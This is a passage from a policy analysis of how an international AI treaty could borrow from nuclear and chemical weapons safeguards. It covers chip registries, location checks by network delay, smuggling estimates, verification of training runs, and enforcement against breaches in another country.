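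That authority is in the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol. It adds activities to the list of things a state must report, even where no nuclear material is present:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle "carried out anywhere" that the state funds, authorises or controls
- the manufacture of certain equipment, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges
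- exports of listed equipment, every quarter, which the importing state must confirm if the agency asks
- a description of every building on a nuclear site

Inspectors can visit any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting there. They can also ask to take environmental samples at locations the state has not declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must make "every reasonable effort" to meet their request at a nearby location or by other means. It may restrict what they see to protect commercial secrets, but not so much that they cannot reach a credible conclusion.

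The rule for private research is lighter. A state has to make a reasonable effort to report work it neither funds nor controls, but only if the work is on its own territory and concerns enrichment, reprocessing or certain waste. This suited an industry in which governments ran most of the sensitive work. Frontier AI developers are mostly private companies, so if A adopted the same clause, it would have no duty to report what its developer was doing in C and D.

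The Additional Protocol is voluntary, as Mayhew (2022) explains in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*. By May 2023, 135 NPT parties without nuclear weapons had ratified an additional protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Iran applied its protocol provisionally from 2016 and stopped in 2021, which left inspectors with less access while its enrichment was growing.

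### Suppliers and the exception for India

Supplier controls are a further layer, also introduced after a failure. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes and called the test a peaceful explosion. The main exporting countries began meeting the following year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member states.

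The group keeps a "trigger list" of reactors, fuel and specialised equipment, named because exporting any of them triggers a demand for safeguards. At first the demand covered only the item sold and what came from it. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the group decided that members should sell listed items only to states that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five nuclear powers. It also adopted a second list for ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses, because Iraq had bought many of these openly.

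Suppliers that required full safeguards as a condition of supply could use one reactor sale to influence a buyer's whole nuclear industry. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export law to goods leaving its territory. Because the buyer's government also consents before delivery, the arrangement avoids most of the legal doubts about American chip rules. For the most sensitive technology, the guidelines circulated by the IAEA (2011) also require buyers to follow the guidelines themselves.

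The Nuclear Suppliers Group could waive its requirement of full safeguards, and it did so for India in September 2008, after an agreement between India and the United States. India had never joined the NPT and kept its weapons. In return for the exemption, it separated its civilian plants from its military ones and placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA inspection. Supporters argued that this put more reactors under inspection than isolating India had done. Critics answered that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, and that the group had rewarded a state for staying outside the treaty.

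Both arguments would apply again if B and other chip suppliers required full inspection of every buyer's large data centres. If D were friendly and strategically useful, it could offer to open only some of its sites. The suppliers would then learn more about D, but D could do the example run's work at a closed site.

### A chemical ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties and its own inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Negotiators could not ban poisonous chemicals outright, because industry uses them to make plastics, medicines and pesticides, so they banned them by purpose. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types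 and quantities that fit that purpose. The drafters wanted the definition to cover chemicals not yet invented.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in its main text and uses separate lists, called schedules, to determine which plants have to report and admit inspectors. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was on no schedule. The general ban already made this illegal, and the parties added such agents to the schedules the following year. An AI treaty could similarly put a lasting ban in its main text and keep a separate technical list that the parties can update more easily.

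The purpose test is harder to apply to AI training. A tonne of sarin has no civilian use, so its type and quantity are good evidence of its purpose. The developer in the example run wants a general model to sell to hospitals, banks and armies, and the same 5×10^26 FLOP would serve all of them, so the amount of compute is poor evidence of purpose. A ban by purpose might work for a narrow class of models, such as those trained to design pathogens, but would give little guidance on a general model.

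Article VII, in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out what each party has to do about private people and companies:

- on its territory, or in other places under its jurisdiction, it must prohibit weapons work by anyone and attach penalties
- in places it controls without having jurisdiction, such as occupied land, it must not permit such work
- it must extend its penal law to its own nationals anywhere in the world, but only to individuals

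The limit to individuals was a compromise between supporters and opponents of extraterritorial law, and states dispute the nationality of companies more often than that of individuals. If an AI treaty copied Article VII, A would have to punish its engineers for an unlicensed run in D but would have no duty to extend the law to the developer's conduct there. This gap matters less while the engineers sit in A and direct the run over a network, because A's duty over its own territory covers both them and their employer. It would matter a great deal if the developer hired foreign staff for a subsidiary in D.

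### Declared plants and challenge inspections

In a normal year, the OPCW carries out routine inspections at about 240 of the several thousand plants that states have declared. Monitoring the sixty or so very large AI data centres would involve less travel, but the inspections would be harder.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including at undeclared sites. The accused state cannot refuse. The Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body of 41 states, can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Inspectors must get access to the site within 108 hours of reaching the country, although the state may shroud equipment and log off computers unrelated to the accusation.

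OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no state had used the power to request a challenge inspection by July 2025. States asked for improvised missions instead, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. Many governments were also poorly prepared for a challenge inspection. According to the same document, 51 of the 193 parties had not designated an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had provided no record of the radio frequencies an inspection team could use.

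Governments have never requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably for political reasons. A request is a public accusation and may expose the accuser's intelligence sources, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim to be innocent. The OPCW's director-general told its council in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the secretariat itself "cannot initiate any investigation" under the convention. The IAEA, by contrast, picks the locations it wants to visit under the Additional Protocol.

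The United States concluded that the Sudanese army used chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies. In July 2026 Washington demanded immediate inspections and confirmed a second round of sanctions, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026). Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention could have requested a challenge inspection. Some members of the OPCW's council took the milder step of asking Sudan for clarification, and in November the OPCW's head was still waiting for Sudan's own investigation. The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026) reports that no state had given the secretariat detailed information about the allegations.

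Syria, like Iraq, showed the limits of relying on a state's declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other states helped to destroy. OPCW inspectors doubted for years that the declaration was complete. After the fall of the Assad government, the OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations might have been involved in the programme and that it had visited 20 of them since March 2025. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, the new authorities added previously undeclared facilities, munitions and storage sites to the declaration in June 2026.

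*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes. That seems legally right. A request would also have shown whether the procedure works against an unwilling state with a powerful ally, which is still unknown.

A challenge inspection might work better against a large training run than against a chemical stockpile, because soldiers can drive shells away in a night but an operator cannot hide 100,000 installed chips in 108 hours. However, the operator can stop the job and delete the logs in minutes, so inspectors would find the chips and perhaps no sign of the training.

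### What "jurisdiction or control" means

The phrase recurs in most of these treaties. The American analysis of the Chemical Weapons Convention uses examples to explain how the phrase's two words differ. Jurisdiction is legal authority, which a state has over its own territory, over ships and aircraft registered there, and sometimes over places in another state. Control is power in practice, such as a state has over its military bases abroad or land it occupies. If B ran a military data centre on a base in C, C would have jurisdiction over the site and B would have control, so a treaty with this phrase would bind both.

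The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 applies the phrase "jurisdiction or control" to the weapons themselves. Negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty considered doing the same but could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed by a company that it partly owns in another country. They applied the phrase to places instead, and made each state responsible for whatever is in those places, whoever owns it.

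The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines applied the words "jurisdiction or control" to the mines, requiring each party to destroy any stockpiled mines that met that description. This caused confusion about American mines abroad, because the United States stayed out of the treaty but kept mines at its bases in several countries that had joined. Norway required the Americans to remove theirs, and they did so in 2002. Germany, Japan, Qatar and Britain (for the island of Diego Garcia) took the position that American mines were not under their jurisdiction or control, so they had nothing to destroy.

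If an AI treaty covered "chips under a state's jurisdiction or control", C could give the same answer, because the chips belong to a company from B and C might have promised a guest state not to interfere with them. The wording "chips in any place under its jurisdiction or control" would leave C much less room to argue.

Neither version clearly makes A responsible for its developer's work abroad. A can give the developer orders, but governments do not normally regard a private company's activities as under the state's control. Negotiators who want to bind A should therefore name companies explicitly.

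### How inspectors work in Taiwan

Taiwan ratified the NPT under the name Republic of China. It lost its seat at the United Nations to the People's Republic of China in 1971 and left the IAEA, but IAEA inspectors have continued to work there. The main legal basis for their inspections is a three-way agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972). A separate 1969 agreement covers a research reactor.

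The three-way agreement between the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States uses the item-based method. The IAEA keeps an inventory of the nuclear material, equipment and facilities that Taiwan has received from the United States, and of what Taiwan has produced with them. While an item is on the inventory, the United States suspends its own right to inspect it. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards to the item, it comes off the inventory, the United States regains its right to inspect it, and the IAEA may pass on what it knows. In 1998 Taiwan also accepted the measures in the Additional Protocol through an exchange of letters, according to the *IAEA* page of Taiwan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear Safety Commission.

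The arrangement depended on American leverage as well as inspectors. After a scientist told the Americans about Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons programme, Washington made Taiwan close the research reactor in 1988. It could do this because Taiwan relied on the United States for reactor fuel and military protection. The chemical treaty has no equivalent arrangement. Taiwan cannot join the convention, according to the American nonprofit NTI, so OPCW inspectors have no role there.

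A three-way agreement could cover Taiwan's chip foundries similarly. A treaty body would list advanced chips as they left the factory, and B would keep dormant rights over them. But B would have less influence than the United States had in 1988, because Taiwan now makes most of the world's advanced chips and B's own designers depend on its foundries.

### Comparing the controls with AI training

| | Nuclear material | Toxic chemicals | AI training |
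|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Tonnes of listed chemicals | Chips |
| Ordinary uses | Power, medicine, research | Most of the chemical industry | Almost everything the same chips do |
| Traces of banned work | Particles that can last for years | Residues in soil, equipment and blood | Logs, which the operator can delete |
| Can someone copy the product? | No | No, though recipes spread | Yes, as a file |
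| Does the threshold age? | Slowly; 8 kg of plutonium for decades | The schedules do, the purpose test does not | Quickly |

Chips are in one respect easier to audit than plutonium, because inspectors can count them and each can have a serial number. Plutonium has to be measured, and a large reprocessing plant can separate 8 tonnes of it a year. A 1% measurement error would amount to 80 kg, ten times the quantity the IAEA wants to detect. Inspectors have to use cameras and seals to make up for this error.

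But a correct count proves much less for chips than for plutonium. If the plutonium accounts balance, nobody has taken enough for a bomb from that store. C's 100,000 chips would all be present at every count even while they trained a forbidden model, so an AI treaty also needs technical checks on what the chips compute.

The AI threshold would also become outdated faster than diplomats could negotiate a treaty. Negotiators began drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980 and finished in 1992. If better algorithms keep halving the computation needed for a given ability every nine months, a threshold agreed at the start of such talks would be sixteen times too high after three years.

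### Whether the nuclear comparison helps

Supporters of the comparison point out that states have already solved several of the legal problems. For decades, inspectors have entered sovereign territory with consent, protected commercial secrets and tracked goods across borders. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an agency like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, draws on past cooperation for ways to check shared AI safety commitments, but notes that these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

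An essay in War on the Rocks, an American security journal, accepts part of this and calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Its example is the 1963 test ban talks, where the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate and did not come from seismologists. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

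The main concern in the essay is that inspection reveals too much. The essay relies on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that states seldom agree on arms control because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. Missile silos are fairly easy to check because they are distinctive and separate from civilian life. Fermenters are harder to check because they can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Large AI clusters fall between these cases, since they are conspicuous from outside but mix commercial, scientific and military work inside. Even summary reports from C's site could show a rival how often the developer runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. Better analysis tools help both inspectors and spies, so the problem may grow as monitoring improves.

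Another objection is that some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that it could not win, whereas a government that expects a lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason for restraint. By the essay's own account, its proposal that the United States and China warn each other of large training runs works only if neither expects a lasting monopoly.

The comparison is therefore more useful for drafting a treaty than for predicting whether states will agree to one. Its clearest practical lesson, from Iraq and Syria, is that a treaty should include access to undeclared sites from the start, because states added it to the nuclear rules only after 27 years and a war.

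Many countries accepted nuclear safeguards in order to receive reactors and fuel. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for the United States to sell China the advanced chips it now restricts, in exchange for inspection of the data centres that use them. That would give China a reason to open its sites, but it would also increase China's computing power, which American export controls exist to prevent.

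## Finding the chips and checking what they are used for

States can enforce a rule on training only if someone can show that a company has broken it. If the developer in the example run trained without a licence, the other parties would need to know that the chips in C and D exist, where they are and what they are computing. The evidence is good for large buildings, fairly good for where chips are, and still poor for what they compute, unless the operator cooperates.

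### What outsiders can see of a site

A large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them from satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and estimates their power capacity partly from the cooling equipment visible in the images. Where governments publish them, permits and applications for grid connections can reveal a site long before the chips arrive. Infrared images can also show the heat from an undeclared site, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates twenty ways of monitoring or restricting AI hardware.

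Frontier runs have also become easier to notice as they have grown. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. The example run draws about 200 megawatts, some 1,300 times as much. Small sites are much harder to find. A thousand H100s with their servers and cooling need about 1.4 megawatts, which is less than a large hospital can use.

This evidence suits a rule that makes hosts declare every large site, because an undeclared 100 MW data centre breaches that rule whatever it is used for. It is much less useful for a rule on training. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would mistake other work, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Without an error rate, a treaty body could use a high reading to justify asking questions, but hardly as proof.

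### Sales records and serial numbers

Sales records show where chips were supposed to go. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that auditors pick a random sample of chips and follow each one through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate the method's effectiveness as low. Smugglers can forge documents, and the records become harder to follow after the first sale, because a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world.

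A registry would record the owner and location of every advanced chip by serial number. BIS already has licence applications and export filings, which show what a buyer has received over the years but not what is in the buyer's building now. With a registry, BIS could demand that an owner send particular chips to the nearest American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, though no government does it yet.

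A fairly small sample would be enough. Suppose that 1,000 of C's 100,000 chips have gone to another country:

- the chance that one randomly chosen chip is still there is 99%
- the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all still there is 0.99^300, or about 5%

A request for 300 chips would therefore expose the loss 95 times out of 100. It would also cause little disruption. An American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year because of faults, and at that rate C's operator would replace about 450 chips a year anyway. The deadline for meeting the request has to be tight, because someone can fly a chip from southern China to Malaysia in an afternoon.

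Inspectors can check serial numbers on site instead, but labels are easy to fake. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle servers to China, and that the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm that the machines work, and suggest electronically authenticating a sample of the chips. They rate video inspections lower, partly because AI can generate convincing live video of a server hall.

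### How a location check works

Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100 at the factory. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a message that only the holder of that key can answer correctly, and times the reply.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the reply takes 10 ms, the signal can have travelled for at most 5 ms in each direction, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment on the way adds delay. In general:

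maximum distance in km = round trip in ms × 100

A cautious inspector would multiply the signal's round-trip time in milliseconds by 150 to get the chip's maximum distance from a landmark in kilometres, because radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

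Suppose that the landmark is in Johor, in southern Malaysia.

| Place | Approximate distance from Johor | Fastest possible reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 30 km | 0.3 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 ms |
| Hainan, in the far south of China | 1,950 km | 19.5 ms |

A chip that replies in 10 ms cannot be in Hainan or anywhere further north in China, even on the more cautious assumption, but it could be in Singapore. The 0.3 ms between Johor and Singapore is less than the ordinary variation in many networks, so the check cannot reliably tell the two apart. The check is precise enough for American export controls, which are mainly meant to keep chips out of China, but not for a territorial rule. If C were Malaysia and D were Singapore, the check could not show which was responsible for a particular chip. Even for export controls, the check would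 be difficult to use in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border.

A chip's fast reply to a server at a known location is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply proves very little, since the chip may be in Shenzhen or just behind a busy router. The law should therefore require the owner to ensure that the chip replies within a set time, and inspectors should visit if it does not. An owner whose chip missed the deadline would have broken a clear duty even if nobody could show where the chip was.

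There are other ways to cheat. Someone who extracted the key from a chip in China could have a computer in Johor answer for it, and someone who gained control of a landmark could falsify its timings. The check also doesn't work while chips are in a box or a warehouse, and smugglers usually divert them in transit, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A registry would help, because BIS could ask about any chip that had not replied within, say, three months of its sale.

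### Tests, Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Researchers have demonstrated a simple version of the check on H100s. In a separate test, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) compared reply times from a rented machine with its true location and eleven false ones. The times were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones. One of the 169 measuring points that responded reported an impossibly short time because its registered location was wrong, so inspectors need to be sure where their measuring points are.

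Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small for an industry of this size. The $12.5 million would pay for about 500 servers.

Customers and governments disagree about tracking Nvidia's chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) notes that China's internet regulator questioned the company in 2025 over claims that its H20 chip could report its location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had a remote off switch. A chip's location can be checked without one, though buyers may not believe that.

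In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate a chip's location from network delay, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Nvidia will use it to confirm the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is at most a few per cent of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse.

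The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some kind of check on advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The committee's text, quoted by Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips. Software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site would each be enough. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not require companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules.

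Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. The objection is sound, although the department could still write stricter rules. The option to audit is useful for secure sites with no outside network connection, where a location check cannot work.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia now requires some customers to use a tracking tool, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. It is still unknown whether the tool would work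 if a government tried hard to defeat it.

According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence act. Congress had not yet passed the act, but it has passed one every year for half a century. If it passes the act this month, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement. The bill covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it would not affect the roughly 72% of AI computing power that is in the United States. A treaty would have to cover the chips there too, or other states would be accepting checks that the United States had avoided.

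### How many chips are missing

Nobody has a reliable count of the controlled chips that have been diverted. In 2025 Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the known cases are an unknown fraction of the total.

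Other evidence of smuggling is in dollars. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be 25,000 chips, or 100,000 a year at the same pace. Smugglers probably charge more, which would mean fewer chips. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At $40,000 each, that would be at least 20,000 chips.

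Customs records suggest a similar scale. Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. That would amount to 80,000 chips if every server held AI chips, though probably not all of them did. These estimates cover different periods and partly overlap, so they can't simply be added up, but together they make a total of tens of thousands of chips a year or more quite plausible.

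Ansari quotes the researcher Haydn Belfield, who wrote that most assessments found the diversion of chips "relatively small and insignificant". Legal sales are larger. The US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

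The number matters more for a treaty on training than for trade policy. If the 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, in 100 days they could almost complete the example run, or nearly five runs of 10^26 FLOP. Most smuggled chips are probably spread over many sites, but Grunewald told Transformer that single shipments can include 10,000 GPUs that go straight into a data centre. A treaty that relied on a registry would therefore start with about enough chips for a frontier run missing from it, unless the parties declared their smuggled chips.

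### What the chips are computing

The easiest evidence to obtain is the operator's billing and usage data, which software can use to estimate what kind of work the chips did. Ansari cites a classifier that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use, network traffic and memory use.

Even with that accuracy, most of the classifier's alarms could be false if few of a site's large jobs are AI training. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs are AI training, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag 19 of the 20 training jobs and 49 of the 980 others. Its results could therefore justify an inspection but not a penalty. No one has systematically tested it against an operator that disguises its work, either.

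In attestation, a chip uses its built-in key to sign a report on its identity and the software that controls it, and a verifier compares the report with a list of approved versions. Nvidia describes this as typically a one-time check at start-up. It can show that a chip in C is a genuine H100 running unmodified firmware, but not that the chip spent the next hundred days training a particular model, or how many operations it performed. Ansari adds that the H100's protected mode did not support jobs that ran across several GPUs, though Nvidia had said it would add this.

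Two proposals would provide the missing information. With on-chip metering, the chip would keep a count of its own operations that its owner could not alter. With proof of training, the developer would regularly save copies of the model's weights and record which data it used, and a verifier would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether the results matched. Ansari's ratings show that both are still far from use.

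| Method | What it can show | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | That a site is busy | Deployable now for rough detection |
| Operator's billing data | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection | That declared chips are present | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | That a job looks like training | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
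| Chip registry | Who should have which chip | Near-term |
| Location check by software | That a chip is within a certain distance | Near-term |
| Attestation that could resist a hostile government | Which software is running | Needs research |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | How the developer made a model | Needs research |
| Several governments jointly approving each run | That every party has agreed to the run | Speculative |

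The methods that a treaty needs most are therefore mostly the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari published the ratings, the mechanisms would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then China may make more of its own advanced chips, and the few companies that could be made to add the mechanisms might no longer dominate the market.

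Other researchers think states need not wait for new chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that can be added quickly to existing data centres. The devices would copy the site's network traffic and store a digital fingerprint of it, so that the operator could not change the records later. Inspectors would then check random samples in rooms with no outside connection, which could show whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one.

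*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six layers of evidence, including features of the chips, separate monitoring devices and reports from staff. Many of these layers still need to be built or tested, but anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

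In the short term, a developer's staff may be the best source of information about what its chips are used for. Its engineers know the purpose of a training run, which no instrument in C can measure. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. A treaty could offer similar rewards for reporting unlicensed training, although engineers in some countries would take a serious risk by coming forward.

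Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which they treat as complementary. Inspection is a form of oversight, and repeating part of a training run is a kind of proof. They start by asking how a broad goal can become a specific claim that someone can check, which is a useful question for drafters. For example, "No customer at C's site used more than 10^25 FLOP last month" is much closer to such a claim than "C's site is not training dangerous models".

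The speed of detection also matters. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks essay, that detecting a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model gives information but no warning. C's part of the example run passes 10^25 FLOP on the third day and finishes on the hundredth. A quarterly report could arrive after the run had ended, while a weekly one would leave about three months to act.

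### Does better checking make agreement harder?

Inspection can expose what a state wants to hide, and Daley's main argument is that this problem reinforces itself. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors can see. The limits leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the treaty in the other country use those doubts to demand more access. More access increases the fear of spying. Because better AI helps spies as well as inspectors, improved monitoring can make an agreement less likely.

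Cryptography is the usual answer to concerns about secrecy. A state could run an agreed program on its private records and prove to another state that the result was correct without showing the records. Location checks can work in a similar way. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures its distance from a landmark and reveals only that it is in a permitted area.

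Daley accepts that such methods can limit what the official channel reveals, but points out that an intelligence service could still combine the result with satellite images, hiring patterns and power data. The methods also cannot determine how much remaining doubt a government will accept. Daley proposes letting the inspected state audit what inspectors collected and kept, and having the parties test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden.

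Daley's argument is strongest for rules on activity, where the evidence comes from logs of a developer's most valuable work, and weaker for rules on place and chips. A rival can already see C's data centre from orbit, and would learn little more from the fact that 100,000 chips replied from within 1,000 km. States could therefore begin with registries and location checks while they test ways of monitoring training. But those checks alone would not have revealed an unlicensed run in the example.

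### Chips already sold, and legal limits on monitoring

Most of the chips that a treaty would cover are already in data centres. A software update may be enough to allow location checks on H100s and newer Nvidia chips, because they already contain the necessary cryptographic key. But the owner has to install the update, and the owners whose chips most need checking are the least likely to do so. Older chips lack the same protected mode, and an American server has no key for checking chips designed in China.

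Supplier states could refuse new chips to anyone who does not update their old ones. Researchers are also studying how to recognise a chip without its key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* uses a fingerprint measured from the hardware, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores the same idea. Inspections and network monitors work with any chip, but only at sites that inspectors know about.

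Privacy law affects some methods more than others. A chip's serial number and location reveal little about any person, but a cloud company's customer records may include personal data, so the treaty would have to authorise their transfer from Europe. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) recommends that software on the chip collect only limited information, such as whether a run has passed a threshold or snapshots of the model's weights, and not the training data. Checking the threshold is sensible, but companies would resist handing over copies of the weights, which are a developer's most valuable secret.

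It is also unclear how far the US government can make a company build monitoring into its products. In 2016 the FBI demanded that Apple help it unlock an iPhone that a gunman used in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI got into the phone another way before a court settled the matter. Bernabei and colleagues expect similar resistance to mandatory software on chips. A clear statute would give the government a stronger position than in 2016, when it relied on a general law from 1789.

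The law on inspections is more settled. Under the Fourth Amendment, the US government generally needs a warrant to inspect business premises if the owner refuses. Courts make an exception for closely regulated industries such as firearms dealing and mining, but AI data centres are probably not among them yet. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets officials ask a judge for a warrant when an owner refuses to admit inspectors. An AI treaty could use the same procedure if a judge could act before the operator deleted the logs.

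## Acting against a breach in another country

Suppose that on day 50 of the example run, the operator's records show that the developer has used 2.5×10^26 FLOP in C and D without a licence. Even with that proof, officials from A, B and E cannot act in C to stop the chips or punish the people responsible unless C agrees. They can ask C for help, or act on whatever is within their own reach.

### What each step depends on

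| Step | Anchor | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the host to inspect the site or cut the power | Place | The host can refuse, or may have no law against the run |
| Request evidence or extradition under a treaty | Place | Slow; extradition usually needs a matching crime in both states |
| Arrest managers, freeze assets or demand records at home | Company | Works only on people, money and records that are there |
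| Refuse export licences, or put the company on a trade blacklist | Chip | Leaves installed chips running |
| Ban or restrict sales of the model | Market | Has little effect until there is something to sell |
| Sanction third parties that deal with the offender | Company or market | Angers allies, some of which forbid their companies to comply |
| Take countermeasures against the host state | None | The host must itself have broken an obligation |

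Police in the country hosting the data centre could enter it within hours if that country's own law forbade the training run. Another country that wants evidence for its own courts normally sends a request under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and the answer can take many months. The operator could delete its logs in the meantime, so the most urgent request is to preserve them. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) lets one party ask another to preserve stored data for at least 60 days, which gives it time to submit the full request.

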